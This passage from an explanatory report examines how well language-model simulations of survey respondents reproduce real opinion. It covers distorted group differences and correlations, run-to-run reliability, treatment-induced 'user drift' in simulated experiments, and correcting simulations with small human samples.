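Human surveys are not a perfect standard either. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports a comparison of several online platforms that recruit survey participants. With the same questions and quotas, estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 percentage points between platforms, largely because the platforms had recruited different people. Ben Warner, who co-led the study, works for the London School of Economics and for Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic surveys, so he has a commercial interest in the finding. Even so, a simulation could be 10 points away from one panel and match another exactly, so the result of a test against a single opt-in panel may depend more on the panel than on the simulation. Pew's randomly selected respondents, or an election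 result, are a much better standard.

### Group differences: too large or too small

Pew's twins exaggerated differences between groups. Verasight's simulated voters understated them in a comparison with a large CNN voter poll, though they mostly got the direction right, with a correlation of 0.79. The way a study collects and combines answers can produce either error.

Suppose half the region's residents live in the city, where 60 percent support the driving charge, and half live in the suburbs, where 20 percent support it.

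| Support for the charge | City | Suburbs | Difference | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 40% |
| Simulator picks the likeliest answer each time | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Simulator exaggerates the typical views of each place | 80% | 0% | 80 points | 40% |
| Simulator gives cautious probabilities | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 40% |

A simulator that has the true percentages but always picks the most likely answer can turn a 40-point difference into a 100-point one. A simulator that gives probabilities, as in the Senate study, avoids this, but its probabilities will be too close together if its estimate of how much place of residence matters is uncertain. This difference in method may explain the opposite results, though the two studies also asked different questions about different groups.

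The last two rows of the table match the residents' overall support exactly, so comparing the regional totals would reveal no error in either. If the authority used the third row to decide where to hold public meetings, it would expect near-unanimous opposition in the suburbs and might not look for supporters there. If it used the last row, it would underestimate how differently the two places would react.

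### Right averages, wrong connections

An exaggerated difference between groups also distorts how answers to separate questions are related. Suppose the survey also includes a question about replacing street parking with cycle lanes, and support matches that for the driving charge: 60 percent in the city, 20 percent in the suburbs and 40 percent overall. Researchers then try to reproduce the answers with two simulators.

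| Share of the region (%) | Residents | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support both policies | 24 | 32 | 16 |
| Only the driving charge | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Only the cycle lanes | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Neither | 44 | 52 | 36 |
| *Total for the driving charge* | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| *Total for the cycle lanes* | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| *Correlation between the answers* | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Both simulators get both totals right but the correlations wrong. Simulator A's estimate of how many residents would back a package containing both policies is a third too high, and simulator B's is a third too low. If the authority wants to find people who might accept one policy in exchange for dropping the other, simulator A finds only half of them.

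Simulator A, from the previous table, puts support at 80 percent in the city and 0 in the suburbs. Its answers to the two questions are unrelated among people who live in the same place, so 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of city residents support both policies, which is 32 percent of the region. All of the correlation comes from place of residence, so it would disappear if the authority looked only at the city. Among real city residents, some correlation would remain, because people who live in the same place still differ in how much they care about the environment.

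Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found this pattern on a large scale. They gave 28 language models demographic profiles, had them answer 52 attitude questions, and compared the answers with those in the 2024 GSS. They were studying *constraint*, political scientists' term for how closely people's beliefs on different issues are linked. In a public with high constraint, someone's view on gun control is a good guide to their views on taxes and abortion.

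They first estimated a correlation for every pair of questions. Most answers fall into a few ordered categories, so they used *polychoric* correlations, which treat each answer as a rough measure of an underlying continuous opinion. Ordinary correlations between coarse categories would understate the links, as with the earlier table of degrees and incomes.

Barrie and Cerina then summarised the correlations in two ways. The first is the share of all variation that lies along the *first principal component*, the single dimension that captures as much of the variation as possible. If every pair of n questions had the same positive correlation r, this share would be

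(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

If every pair of 52 questions had a correlation of 0.1, one dimension would account for 12 percent of the variation in answers. With a correlation of 0.3, it would account for 31 percent. Modest increases in the correlations between questions can therefore make it look as if one left–right scale explains much of what a population believes.

The second summary uses the determinant of the table of correlations. This number is 1 when all the questions are unrelated and 0 when the answer to one follows exactly from the others. For two questions it is 1 − r², which gives 0.89 for the residents in the example and 0.56 for simulator A. The determinant reflects every relation between the questions, including those outside the main dimension.

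The simulated people had substantially higher constraint than the real ones. To check that this wasn't due to chance in the human survey, Barrie and Cerina repeatedly redrew the GSS respondents and filled in missing answers several times. Removing the influence of the profile's demographics reduced constraint much more for the models than for people, as it would for simulator A. Too much of the connection between the simulated beliefs came from the few facts in the profile.

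The models also overemphasised the main dimension of American opinion and lacked some of the smaller ones. In real surveys, these smaller dimensions come from people who don't fit the standard pattern, such as someone who wants both higher taxes and tighter limits on immigration. A company that looks for customer segments in simulated answers will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the rest.

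Rich profiles do not reliably solve this, even those that greatly improved the answer distributions for single questions. Jia and colleagues sorted the Dutch respondents into clusters with similar answers, did the same for their twins, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Their measure, the *adjusted Rand index*, is based on how many pairs of people both groupings put together or both keep apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. In the test on the panel's regular questionnaires, 11 of the 12 combinations of simulator and profile scored 0.011 or less. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5 with earlier answers chosen by similar wording, scored 0.133.

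In an early study of the problem, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's simulated respondents with the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. The average scores were close to the human ones, but the answers varied too little, and regression coefficients often differed significantly from those in the real data. A regression coefficient measures how much an answer changes with one attribute when the others stay the same. In the example, living in the city raises a real resident's support for the charge by 40 points, but the increase would be 80 points in simulator A's answers.

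According to Kennedy and colleagues, later papers have generally cited this study as an example of how well language models can reproduce public opinion. However, the simulation reproduced only the averages well. It was inaccurate on the results needed to understand why people hold an opinion or to decide which groups to address.

### The same study a week later

Bisbee and colleagues also ran the same prompt over a three-month period and got significantly different results. Small changes in wording altered the distribution of answers too. Companies can update the model behind a service without changing its name, so a study that ran in April may be impossible to repeat in July.

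Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr have since tested reliability much more thoroughly. Their research centre summarises the work in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran the same survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each with a new human sample from Prolific. In parallel, they produced 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covers 123 variables and 11,648 human and simulated respondents.

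They compared three ways of generating the respondents. In the simplest, one prompt asked the model for a whole batch. The second built the respondents one after another. The third had two stages, in which the model first wrote a diverse set of profiles and then expanded it into a larger sample. The researchers tested how often the results of repeated waves were consistent:

- One prompt for a whole batch: 0.59
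- One respondent after another: 0.75
- Profiles first, then a larger sample: 0.86
- Human samples: 0.87

The human score is below 1 because each wave reached different people, so it is a more sensible target than perfect agreement. By this standard, the two-stage method was about as reliable as a human survey. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved reliability.

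Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that real support for the driving charge is 34 percent and two methods each produce three weekly estimates.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 58% | 59% | 57% | 58% | 24 points too high |
| Method 2 | 26% | 43% | 33% | 34% | None |

Method 1 is far more consistent, but it gives the same wrong answer every week. Averaging repeated runs of Method 2 would help, while repeating Method 1 would only make the authority more confident in its error. An injected preference produces the same kind of consistent error, as it did with the five models that Amidei and colleagues compared.

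Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable between waves, but product perceptions, scales made up of several questions and relations between variables were much less stable. This is a problem for market researchers, who are usually more interested in product perceptions than in the demographics of a sample they generated. Barrie and Cerina also found systematic errors in relations between variables, so even stable relations need to be compared with human data.

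### Other models and other prompts

Changing the model made little difference in the Dutch study. With the best type of profile, the share of matching answers was 53.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 53.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 51.0 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Results should be easier to reproduce with another model when the profiles stay the same and come from real people. When each model writes its own profiles, as in Amidei's study, changing the model also changes the population being simulated.

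Agreement between simulators is weak evidence that they are right. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models can share an error. Barrie and Cerina found too much constraint across the models they tested, and a team that compared two of those models might have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

Researchers also cannot count on newer models to fix such errors. When Verasight tried newer models in its June 2026 study, the results did not improve. Researchers therefore need to test each new simulator, even when it scores higher on general benchmarks, because those benchmarks rarely measure how well a model reproduces the mix of opinions in a population.

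The prompt can matter as much as the model. Kennedy and colleagues found that reordering the facts in a profile could shift overall results by 10 points or more. In the driving charge example, a profile that ends with "owns two cars" might produce more opposition than one that starts with it. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for market researchers, warns that the order and labels of the answer options can also bias results.

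A designer can measure this by running the study with several random orders. If support for the charge ranges from 52 to 63 percent, the authority should report that range. The usual margin of error for 1,000 respondents, about 3 points, covers only sampling error and would badly understate the uncertainty. Randomising the order for each profile would average out part of the effect but leave any error that all the orders share.

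According to the same guidelines, variety added through the prompt can't include reactions that nobody expected, because the researcher chooses it in advance. An instruction to make some residents angry about the charge will produce angry residents, but the authority will have decided how many there are and probably what they are angry about.

### Three dates to keep apart

The profiles, the simulator's training data and the simulated survey each have their own date. For example, the authority might give profiles from a 2024 survey to a model whose training data end in early 2026, and ask it a question about December 2026.

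These dates can conflict. Suppose Paris raised its parking fees in 2025. An earlier profile describes a resident who was content with the cost of driving, but the model's training data may cover the increase and the protests that followed. The model's answer could reflect the resident's mood before the increase, the general mood afterwards or some mixture. Kim and Cho faced this problem because their Korean profiles and simulators were newer than the survey they tried to reproduce.

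Telling the simulator which date to assume may help, but it does not erase what the model has learned about later events. For events after the training data end, the researcher has to supply the news in the prompt and so decides which news the simulated residents have heard, although real residents would have followed it to very different degrees.

A designer can check how quickly a simulation goes out of date by testing it on surveys from several years. If the error is 4 points for 2023, 5 for 2024 and 11 for 2026, the earlier figures are a poor guide to next year's error. The surveys should use the same questions each year, because harder questions could also increase the error.

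### What another team needs to repeat a study

Researchers need more than a published percentage and the name of a chatbot to repeat a study, because any of the choices above could change the result. Pew's report gives the text of its prompts and the full list of profile variables in appendices, and Jia and colleagues put more details of their method in a public repository. A complete record would include the following.

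| What to record | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Source and date of the profiles, with the rules for selecting and weighting people | Panels with the same quotas can still contain different people |
| Exact version of the generator, its settings and its prompts | Different models write different populations from the same information |
| All profiles, including rejected ones and the reason for each rejection | A filter can change the mix of people |
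| Exact version of the simulator, its settings and the dates of each run | The same prompt can give different results months later |
| Full prompts, including the order of facts and answer options | Reordering the facts can shift the overall result |
| All raw answers, including refusals and invalid ones | Leaving these out can remove some groups more than others |

Rejected profiles are the easiest item to forget. Suppose a generator writes 1,200 profiles, 200 of which describe people who are angry with their local council. A second model, asked to remove implausible or offensive text, rejects 120 of those 200 and 80 of the others. Profiles of angry people then make up 80 of the remaining 1,000, down from 17 to 8 percent. Another team that sees only the final set might blame the generator for a shortage that the filter caused.

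Teams that use real profiles often can't publish everything because of privacy. They can still publish the questions, the code and the rules for selecting people, so that others can repeat the method with their own participants. They can also keep the original profiles in secure storage and run another team's simulator on them.

Saved profiles and an unchanged simulator make it possible to find out why two studies disagree. Suppose the original study put support for the driving charge at 58 percent, and a second team, with its own profiles and a newer simulator, gets 44. The teams can swap one part at a time:

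| Support for the charge | Original simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Original profiles | 58% | 56% |
| New profiles | 46% | 44% |

Changing the profiles lowers the estimate by 12 points with either simulator, while changing the simulator lowers it by only 2. The teams should compare their profiles first, starting with attributes closely related to the question, such as car ownership. Testing the two changes separately requires access to the original simulator. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but a team using an open-weight model can keep a copy and run it again years later.

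## Can an experiment on simulated people show cause and effect?

In the driving charge example, 60 percent of the answers from the transport authority's 1,000 profiles supported the charge when the question was plain, and 72 percent did when it included a sentence about spending the money on better trains. If the authority used the same profiles for both versions, the two groups match exactly on car ownership and everything else the profiles record, so the added sentence looks like the only possible cause of the 12-point difference.

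Researchers can rarely give the same person both versions, because someone who has answered one remembers it when she reads the other. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that a simulated respondent removes this constraint. But the simulator constructs the person each time from the whole prompt, including the treatment. It has to infer whatever the profile leaves out, and it can use a sentence about trains in the treatment as a clue to who is answering. The same profile can therefore produce a different person in each condition.

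### A higher price suggests a different customer

Gui and Toubia (2023) were the first to describe this problem, in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They asked GPT-4, acting as a shopper, how likely it was to buy a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at various prices. The answer did not change between $2 and $4. Across 40 types of grocery product, a 10 percent price rise reduced simulated purchases by about 1.4 percent, whereas studies of real shops typically find a reduction of 18 to 30 percent.

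Follow-up questions suggested why. When Coca-Cola cost more, the simulated shopper also reported a higher price for Pepsi, higher past prices and higher prices in nearby shops. The reported outside temperature also varied with the price. Most of these things vary together in ordinary sales data. A $6 pack suggests an expensive shop or a rich customer, so raising the price in the prompt can also change the simulated customer. If richer customers are more willing to pay, the experiment understates the effect of the price.

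Gui and Toubia tried two remedies. The first was to describe the situation in more detail. Stating the price of competing products made demand respond more realistically, but other details made it less realistic. For example, when the prompt added that the customer cared more about quality than price, purchases rose as the product became more expensive.

The second remedy was to tell the model that the shop was running an experiment and setting the price at random. A 10 percent price rise then reduced purchases by about 14 percent, and the reported price of competing products varied much less. However, the simulated customers responded less to the price when the prompt mentioned a wider range of prices, perhaps because a shop willing to try extreme prices is unusual.

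Stronger models also needed a description of the experiment. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the price experiment with five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. None reproduced the human pattern of buying less as the price rises when given the plain prompt, but all five did when given a description of the experiment. GPT-4o's written reasoning showed that it had treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and refused to buy, so some of the failure came from misreading the situation rather than from imagining a richer customer.

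However, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that revealing the design can change the psychological process the study is meant to simulate. A shopper who knows that the price is part of an experiment may not think about it as an ordinary shopper would.

### How a simulation differs from a randomised trial

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, turned this observation into a general theory. Let L be the attributes written in the profile, X the complete person including everything unwritten, A the treatment and Y the answer. In a randomised trial, the average answer under treatment a among people with profile L is

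average answer = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L), summed over all possible people X.

The first factor is how a particular person answers under that treatment. The second is how common that person is among people who fit the profile. It does not mention A, because chance decides who gets which treatment. In a simulation, the average is

average answer = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L).

The mix of people now changes with the treatment, which Lin and colleagues call *user drift*. This happens because language models learn from text about people who were not randomly assigned to treatments. Someone discussing training plans in technical detail with a coach is probably a keen athlete, so a model playing "a 30-year-old man" in that conversation will tend to make him one. With a coach who keeps to generalities, the model may make him less active, so comparing the two coaches would also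 mean comparing two different men.

A real person's traits exist before the treatment, but in a simulation the treatment appears in the text before the model fills in any unstated traits, so it can influence them. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a simulated experiment as an observational study, in which the groups may have differed from the start.

### A false effect of 12 points

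Suppose the sentence about trains has no effect on anyone. Regular train users support the driving charge 90 percent of the time and everyone else 50 percent, whichever version they read. Suppose also that the profiles do not record how people travel, and that the simulator treats more profiles as train users when the question mentions trains.

| | Plain question | Question that mentions trains |
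|---|---|---|
| Train users among the simulated residents | 25% | 55% |
| Support among train users | 90% | 90% |
| Support among everyone else | 50% | 50% |
| Overall support | 60% | 72% |

The whole 12-point difference is false. It equals the change in the share of train users (0.55 − 0.25) multiplied by the difference that train use makes to the answer (0.90 − 0.50). By contrast, an injected preference would give both versions the same wrong share and, in this example, leave no difference between them.

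When the treatment does have an effect, drift adds to it or subtracts from it:

true effect = observed effect − bias from drift

If the sentence raised support by 5 points in both groups, the simulation would show a rise of 17 points instead of 5. Drift could also hide the effect. The promise of better trains might suggest a place where the trains are bad and few people use them. If the share of train users fell from 25 to 12.5 percent, that change alone would lower overall support by 5 points. It would cancel the 5-point rise from the sentence, and the simulation would show no effect.

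### Traits that the treatment cannot change

Nobody can observe every attribute of a simulated person, so Lin and colleagues check for drift with *negative control outcomes*, an idea from epidemiology. These are traits that the treatment can't change in a real person but that depend on the same unwritten attributes as the answer. For example, reading a sentence about trains can't change how someone travelled to work last month, so if the simulated residents' reported journeys differ between the two versions, the residents themselves have changed.

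For each profile, the researchers ask about such a trait in both conditions and calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of answers. If every profile in the example had the table's shares of train users, the distance would be |0.55 − 0.25| = 0.30. The distance measures how much the simulated people change between conditions, and the resulting error in support for the charge could be larger or smaller.

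Even without drift, the measured distance is rarely zero, because two small samples differ by chance. If half the simulated people have a trait, the expected distance is about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and about 0.25 with five. A designer can estimate this baseline by running the same condition twice and comparing the results.

A low distance is reassuring only if the trait is relevant. Eye colour would probably stay the same in both versions of the train question, but that would not be evidence about train use. A trait can also be too closely related to the subject, because the treatment may really change it. For example, the sentence about trains could change a real person's opinion of the train service, so that opinion would be a poor control.

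### Fixing the missing attributes

Once the test finds drift, Lin and colleagues reduce it by adding attributes to the profile:

1. Run each profile several times in both conditions. Ask the main question and the control questions in separate copies of the conversation, so that one answer cannot influence another.
2. Average the total variation distance over all profiles, and stop if it is below a chosen limit.
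3. Otherwise, ask the simulated person about a missing attribute in both conditions. Pool the answers for each profile and pick one at random.
4. Write that answer into the profile for both conditions and start again with new conversations.

In the driving charge example, pooling the answers gives (25 + 55) ÷ 2 = 40 percent train users. With this share in both conditions, support is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 66 percent for either version, and the false effect disappears.

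The 40 percent is still only an average of two guesses by the model. If a travel survey found that 20 percent of residents use trains regularly, true support would be 58 percent. The procedure has balanced the two conditions, but it hasn't made the population realistic. The unrealistic mix of people would also distort the size of a real effect if the sentence persuaded train users more than drivers. Lin and colleagues found that the overall mix of simulated people could change as they added attributes, and they treat this as a separate problem of external validity.

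They add attributes two at a time and stop as early as possible. Long profiles cost more to run and can be harder for a model to follow, and each fixed detail may narrow the population further.

### Three tests with six simulators

Lin and colleagues tried the procedure on one survey experiment and on two tests of AI agents that recommend books or films.

| | Survey | Book and film recommendations |
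|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A statement arguing that border security should be a high or a low priority | An AI agent discusses a title in a positively or negatively biased way |
| Main question | Is reducing illegal immigration a high or low priority? | How likely are you to read the book or watch the film? |
| Negative controls | Citizenship, ideology, party, race, priority of five other issues | Citizenship, ideology, party, race, whether the person had heard of the title |

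The profiles began with only age and sex, taken from real people. The researchers then added region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance, and after those the simulated person's answers to 20 questions chosen for the task. The simulators were two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each experiment used 100 profiles with 30 runs per condition, but Gemini had only 10 profiles and five runs because it needed so much computing.

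Before any adjustment, the negative controls differed substantially between conditions for most models. In the survey, adding attributes eventually reduced this difference. In the recommendation tests, the results depended on the model. The difference clearly shrank for Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, but changed little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects also shifted during the first few rounds and then settled, as expected if drift had distorted the first estimates.

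The size of the improvement is less clear, because Lin and colleagues show the distances and effects before and after adjustment only as curves, without numbers. They also did not compare the adjusted effects with a matching experiment on people. An estimate that has stabilized may still be wrong if the remaining drift involves attributes that none of the questions covered.

Some of the measured drift in the survey may be genuine persuasion. One control question asked how much priority the government should give to terrorism, and one of the two statements cited national security. Real people could well change their answer after reading that statement. Citizenship and race are much safer controls, though less closely related to the main question.

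Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more, because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the conversation. The film test fits this idea, since GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B hardly drifted. But Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted most in the survey, so choosing a weak simulator does not reliably prevent drift.

### When the true value is "no preference"

Writing an attribute into the profile works only if the simulator follows it. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing one trait of a simulated person and checking whether an unrelated choice changed too. For example, they switched a person from cautious to risk-seeking and offered a choice between a bright orange and a dull grey phone case. When the profile didn't mention colour preference, the choice of case often changed with the attitude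 to risk.

Stating a definite colour preference in the profile nearly stopped this. Across five open models and 477 test scenarios, the probability of choosing a given option then moved by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6 percent of scenarios. When the profile instead stated that the person had no colour preference, the probability moved by that much in 38 to 76 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. Detailed life stories did not solve the problem.

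People are often indifferent to the subject of a question. Many Paris residents, for example, have no particular opinion of trains, but the simulator may give them one when the question mentions trains, even if their profiles accurately record their indifference.

Irrelevant details of an experiment can also change its result. Ren and colleagues had cautious and risk-seeking simulated people choose between two investment funds whose brochures had randomly assigned colours. Attitude to risk changed the share choosing the riskier fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the other muted, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. These figures are averages over five models, and in two of them swapping the colours made little or no difference to the effect.

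The models' answers were usually correct when they stated that the person had no colour preference, even when the models' choices shifted. Questions about a simulated person's traits can therefore miss drift that affects her choices. Negative controls should include some choices as well as questions about traits. In the driving charge study, for example, one control could be a choice between two holiday destinations.

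### What real profiles change

A real profile fixes the true values of more attributes than age and sex. If it records that Claire, the payroll clerk, drives to work, the simulator is less likely to make her a train user. Anything the profile omits can still drift, and adding true information does not always improve the result. Gui and Toubia showed this in a later version of their study, using profiles of real people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset.

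| Information in the profile | Number of attributes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | 0.225 |
| Plus how easily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Plus patience and aversion to risk | 18 | 0.141 |
| Plus seven more traits, including financial literacy and environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding one highly relevant attribute more than halved the error, but adding the next ten reversed most of that improvement. Gui and Toubia added the attributes in a single order, so the table does not show how much any one of them would increase the error in a different profile. Still, the result is a strong argument against giving the simulator every available fact about a person.

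A simulator given real profiles can also misjudge the effect of the treatment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, gave three older, low-cost models the profiles of 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions across 62 countries. On scales from 0 to 100, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as accurate as simple regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with just over 4 for the regressions.

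Realistic answers were also a poor guide to which simulation estimated the effects well. Li and Ji selected the prompt that best matched people's answers in the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. That prompt gave worse estimates of the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Drift could explain some of this, but the models also seemed not to capture how the interventions changed behaviour. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the simulated attitudes generally responded, but the simulated actions showed no consistent pattern.

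In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside to test the models. The researchers trained four models on related studies and then gave them real participants' profiles. The models estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

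Training the models on a pilot sample from each trial brought the simulated vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the estimated effects followed chance differences in the pilot. In Sweden, the pilot showed an effect of 1.6 points for the payment, and models trained only on the pilot estimated 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all the treatments in the two trials, predicting no effect was about as accurate as using the models, given the uncertainty in the human results.

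Simulations have a better record when researchers pool many experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), cited in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, found strong correlations between predicted and real effects across a large set of social science experiments, although the models systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A simulation may therefore help a researcher choose which of 20 messages to test on people, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular message will raise support by 12 points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts repairs to prompts and models with statistical calibration, which uses human data to keep an estimated effect valid under explicit assumptions.

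### Designing profiles for an experiment

A profile meant for an experiment needs the attributes that connect the treatment with the answer. For the sentence about trains, these include how a resident travels to work, how far she lives from a station and whether she owns a car. Published studies can suggest others, as they do in MetaPersona. General demographics can't replace these attributes. In Lin and colleagues' survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, and only religion and the questions chosen for the task reduced it.

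The values should come from records or surveys where possible. If the authority has to use the simulator to fill in a missing attribute, it should use the same value in both conditions and label it as generated by the model, so that nobody mistakes it for information about real Parisians.

Even a complete profile of a person leaves out her surroundings. Most of what changed in the Coca-Cola experiment, such as the price of Pepsi, was a fact about the shop. The authority should therefore add the same short description of the situation to both versions, including the current price of a monthly train pass and the proposed amount of the charge. Each fact can get too much weight, so the authority should also check whether the result changes when it leaves one out.

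A dataset with recorded attributes also allows a stricter test for drift. The authority can remove a known attribute from the profiles, such as how each resident travels to work, and ask the simulated residents about it in both conditions. Suppose 20 percent of the real residents take the train to work, while 25 percent of the simulated residents say they do when asked the plain question and 55 percent say so when the sentence about trains is added. The simulated figure was then only 5 points too high before the treatment, and the added sentence raised it by another 30.

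## How can a small human sample check and correct a simulation?

The transport authority can't tell from simulated answers alone how far they are from the real ones, but it can ask some real residents the same question. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, argue that simulated studies in general should include at least some human responses, so that the simulation amplifies the human sample instead of replacing it.

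In a *mixed design*, researchers simulate many people and also ask a small random sample of real people the same question. They simulate the people in the sample too, and the average difference between their real and simulated answers estimates the simulation's error. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) introduced this design to sociology in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. It uses a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference*. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, point out that the method's basic idea is much older, since survey statisticians have long used models to make estimates more precise and random samples to correct the models' errors.

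### The corrected estimate

The basic formula is

corrected estimate = simulated mean + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose 58 percent of a large set of simulated residents support the driving charge. The authority also asks 200 real residents and finds that 40 percent support it, compared with 55 percent of their simulated counterparts. The corrected estimate is 58 + (40 − 55) = 43 percent.

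The formula adds 3 points to the sample's real result of 40, giving 43, because simulated support is 3 points lower among the 200 than in the large set. This suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many opponents. A constant bias in the simulator does not affect the estimate. If the simulator overstated everyone's support by another 5 points, the 58 and the 55 would both rise by 5, and the estimate would still be 43.

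Whether those 3 points improve the estimate depends on how well the simulator distinguishes supporters from opponents. If it can't, the 3 points are just noise. A more general version of the formula therefore gives the adjustment a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = real mean + λ × (simulated mean of the large set − simulated mean of the sample)

The authority reports 40 percent if λ = 0, which ignores the simulation, and 43 percent again if λ = 1. The best λ is the covariance of the real and simulated answers divided by the variance of the simulated ones. When both sets of answers have the same variance, this equals r, their correlation across people for that question. If r is 0.2, the estimate is 40.6 percent.

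### When the simulation saves interviews

Let Y be a person's real answer, S the simulated one and n the number of interviews. With a very large simulated set, the variance of the corrected estimate is Var(Y − λS) ÷ n. The best weight reduces this to

variance = (1 − r²) × Var(Y) ÷ n

An estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of Var(Y) ÷ n, so n interviews combined with the simulation give the same precision as n ÷ (1 − r²) interviews alone. The table compares the best weight with a weight of 1 for a sample of 200, assuming that real and simulated answers have the same variance.

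| Correlation r | Equivalent interviews, λ = 1 | Equivalent interviews, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |

At r = 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues measured for their digital twins, the simulation saves eight interviews. At the $40 per usable profile paid to Twin-2K-500 participants, that is about $320, which could easily be less than the simulation costs to set up. At r = 0.7, it would save 192 interviews, or nearly $7,700. Saving that many requires a large simulated set. With only 1,000 simulated people beyond the 200 interviewed, the 392 in the last row falls to about 338.

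The first column of results shows that a correction with full weight can be worse than using no simulation. This often happens in practice. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, tested the method on 68 questions from Twin-2K-500. Full weight increased the variance for 37 questions and left it about the same for 21. The best weight was zero for 26 questions, and the best weights reduced the variance by only 4.1 percent on average.

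Their results also show that a simulator can be accurate and still be useless for the correction. The simulator's accuracy on questions about anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, was the fourth highest among 14 types of task. But its answers barely predicted who would answer higher or lower than average, so the best weight was close to zero.

Wei and Zhu found similarly small gains on 83 questions from the GSS and a large American health survey. Language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3 percent on average. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys increased it by 7.5 percent for the GSS and 12.2 percent for the health survey. The gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients than for averages.

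Language models have an advantage when there are no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5 mini's predictions of people's ratings of their own health correlated 0.44 with the real answers, about as well as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. A conventional model trained on only 100 people reached 0.33. The driving charge is a new question, so the authority would have no earlier answers to use.

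### Asking more people the harder questions

A survey with several questions can gain more from its interviews by asking some questions of more people than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that, if every answer costs the same and every question matters equally, the number of people asked each question should be proportional to the square root of that question's remaining variance after correction.

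Suppose this variance is 0.04 for one question and 0.16 for another, and the authority can afford 300 answers. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.4, so it should ask 100 people the first question and 200 the second. This makes the sum of the two squared errors 10 percent lower than if it asked 150 people each question.

The authority has to decide how many people to ask each question before it has any answers. Ye and Yoganarasimhan therefore trained a model on the wording of earlier questions to predict which new ones would be hard to correct. Using these predictions to allocate interviews, together with the correction, reduced the average squared error by 11.4 percent on Twin-2K-500 and 10.5 percent on a US election survey. The correction alone, with equal numbers of people per question, reduced it by 3.6 and 1.5 percent. A wrong prediction wastes some interviews but does not bias the results,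 because the correction still uses the real answers to each question.

### Train the simulator or correct its answers?

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the simulator. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning and correction, using two panel surveys with questions on nutrition, politics and economics. Simulation without correction produced biases of 24 to 86 percent. Adding correction reduced the bias to less than 5 percent and increased the effective sample size by up to 14 percent. Using most of the human answers for correction gave much better estimates than the common practice of using them all for fine-tuning.

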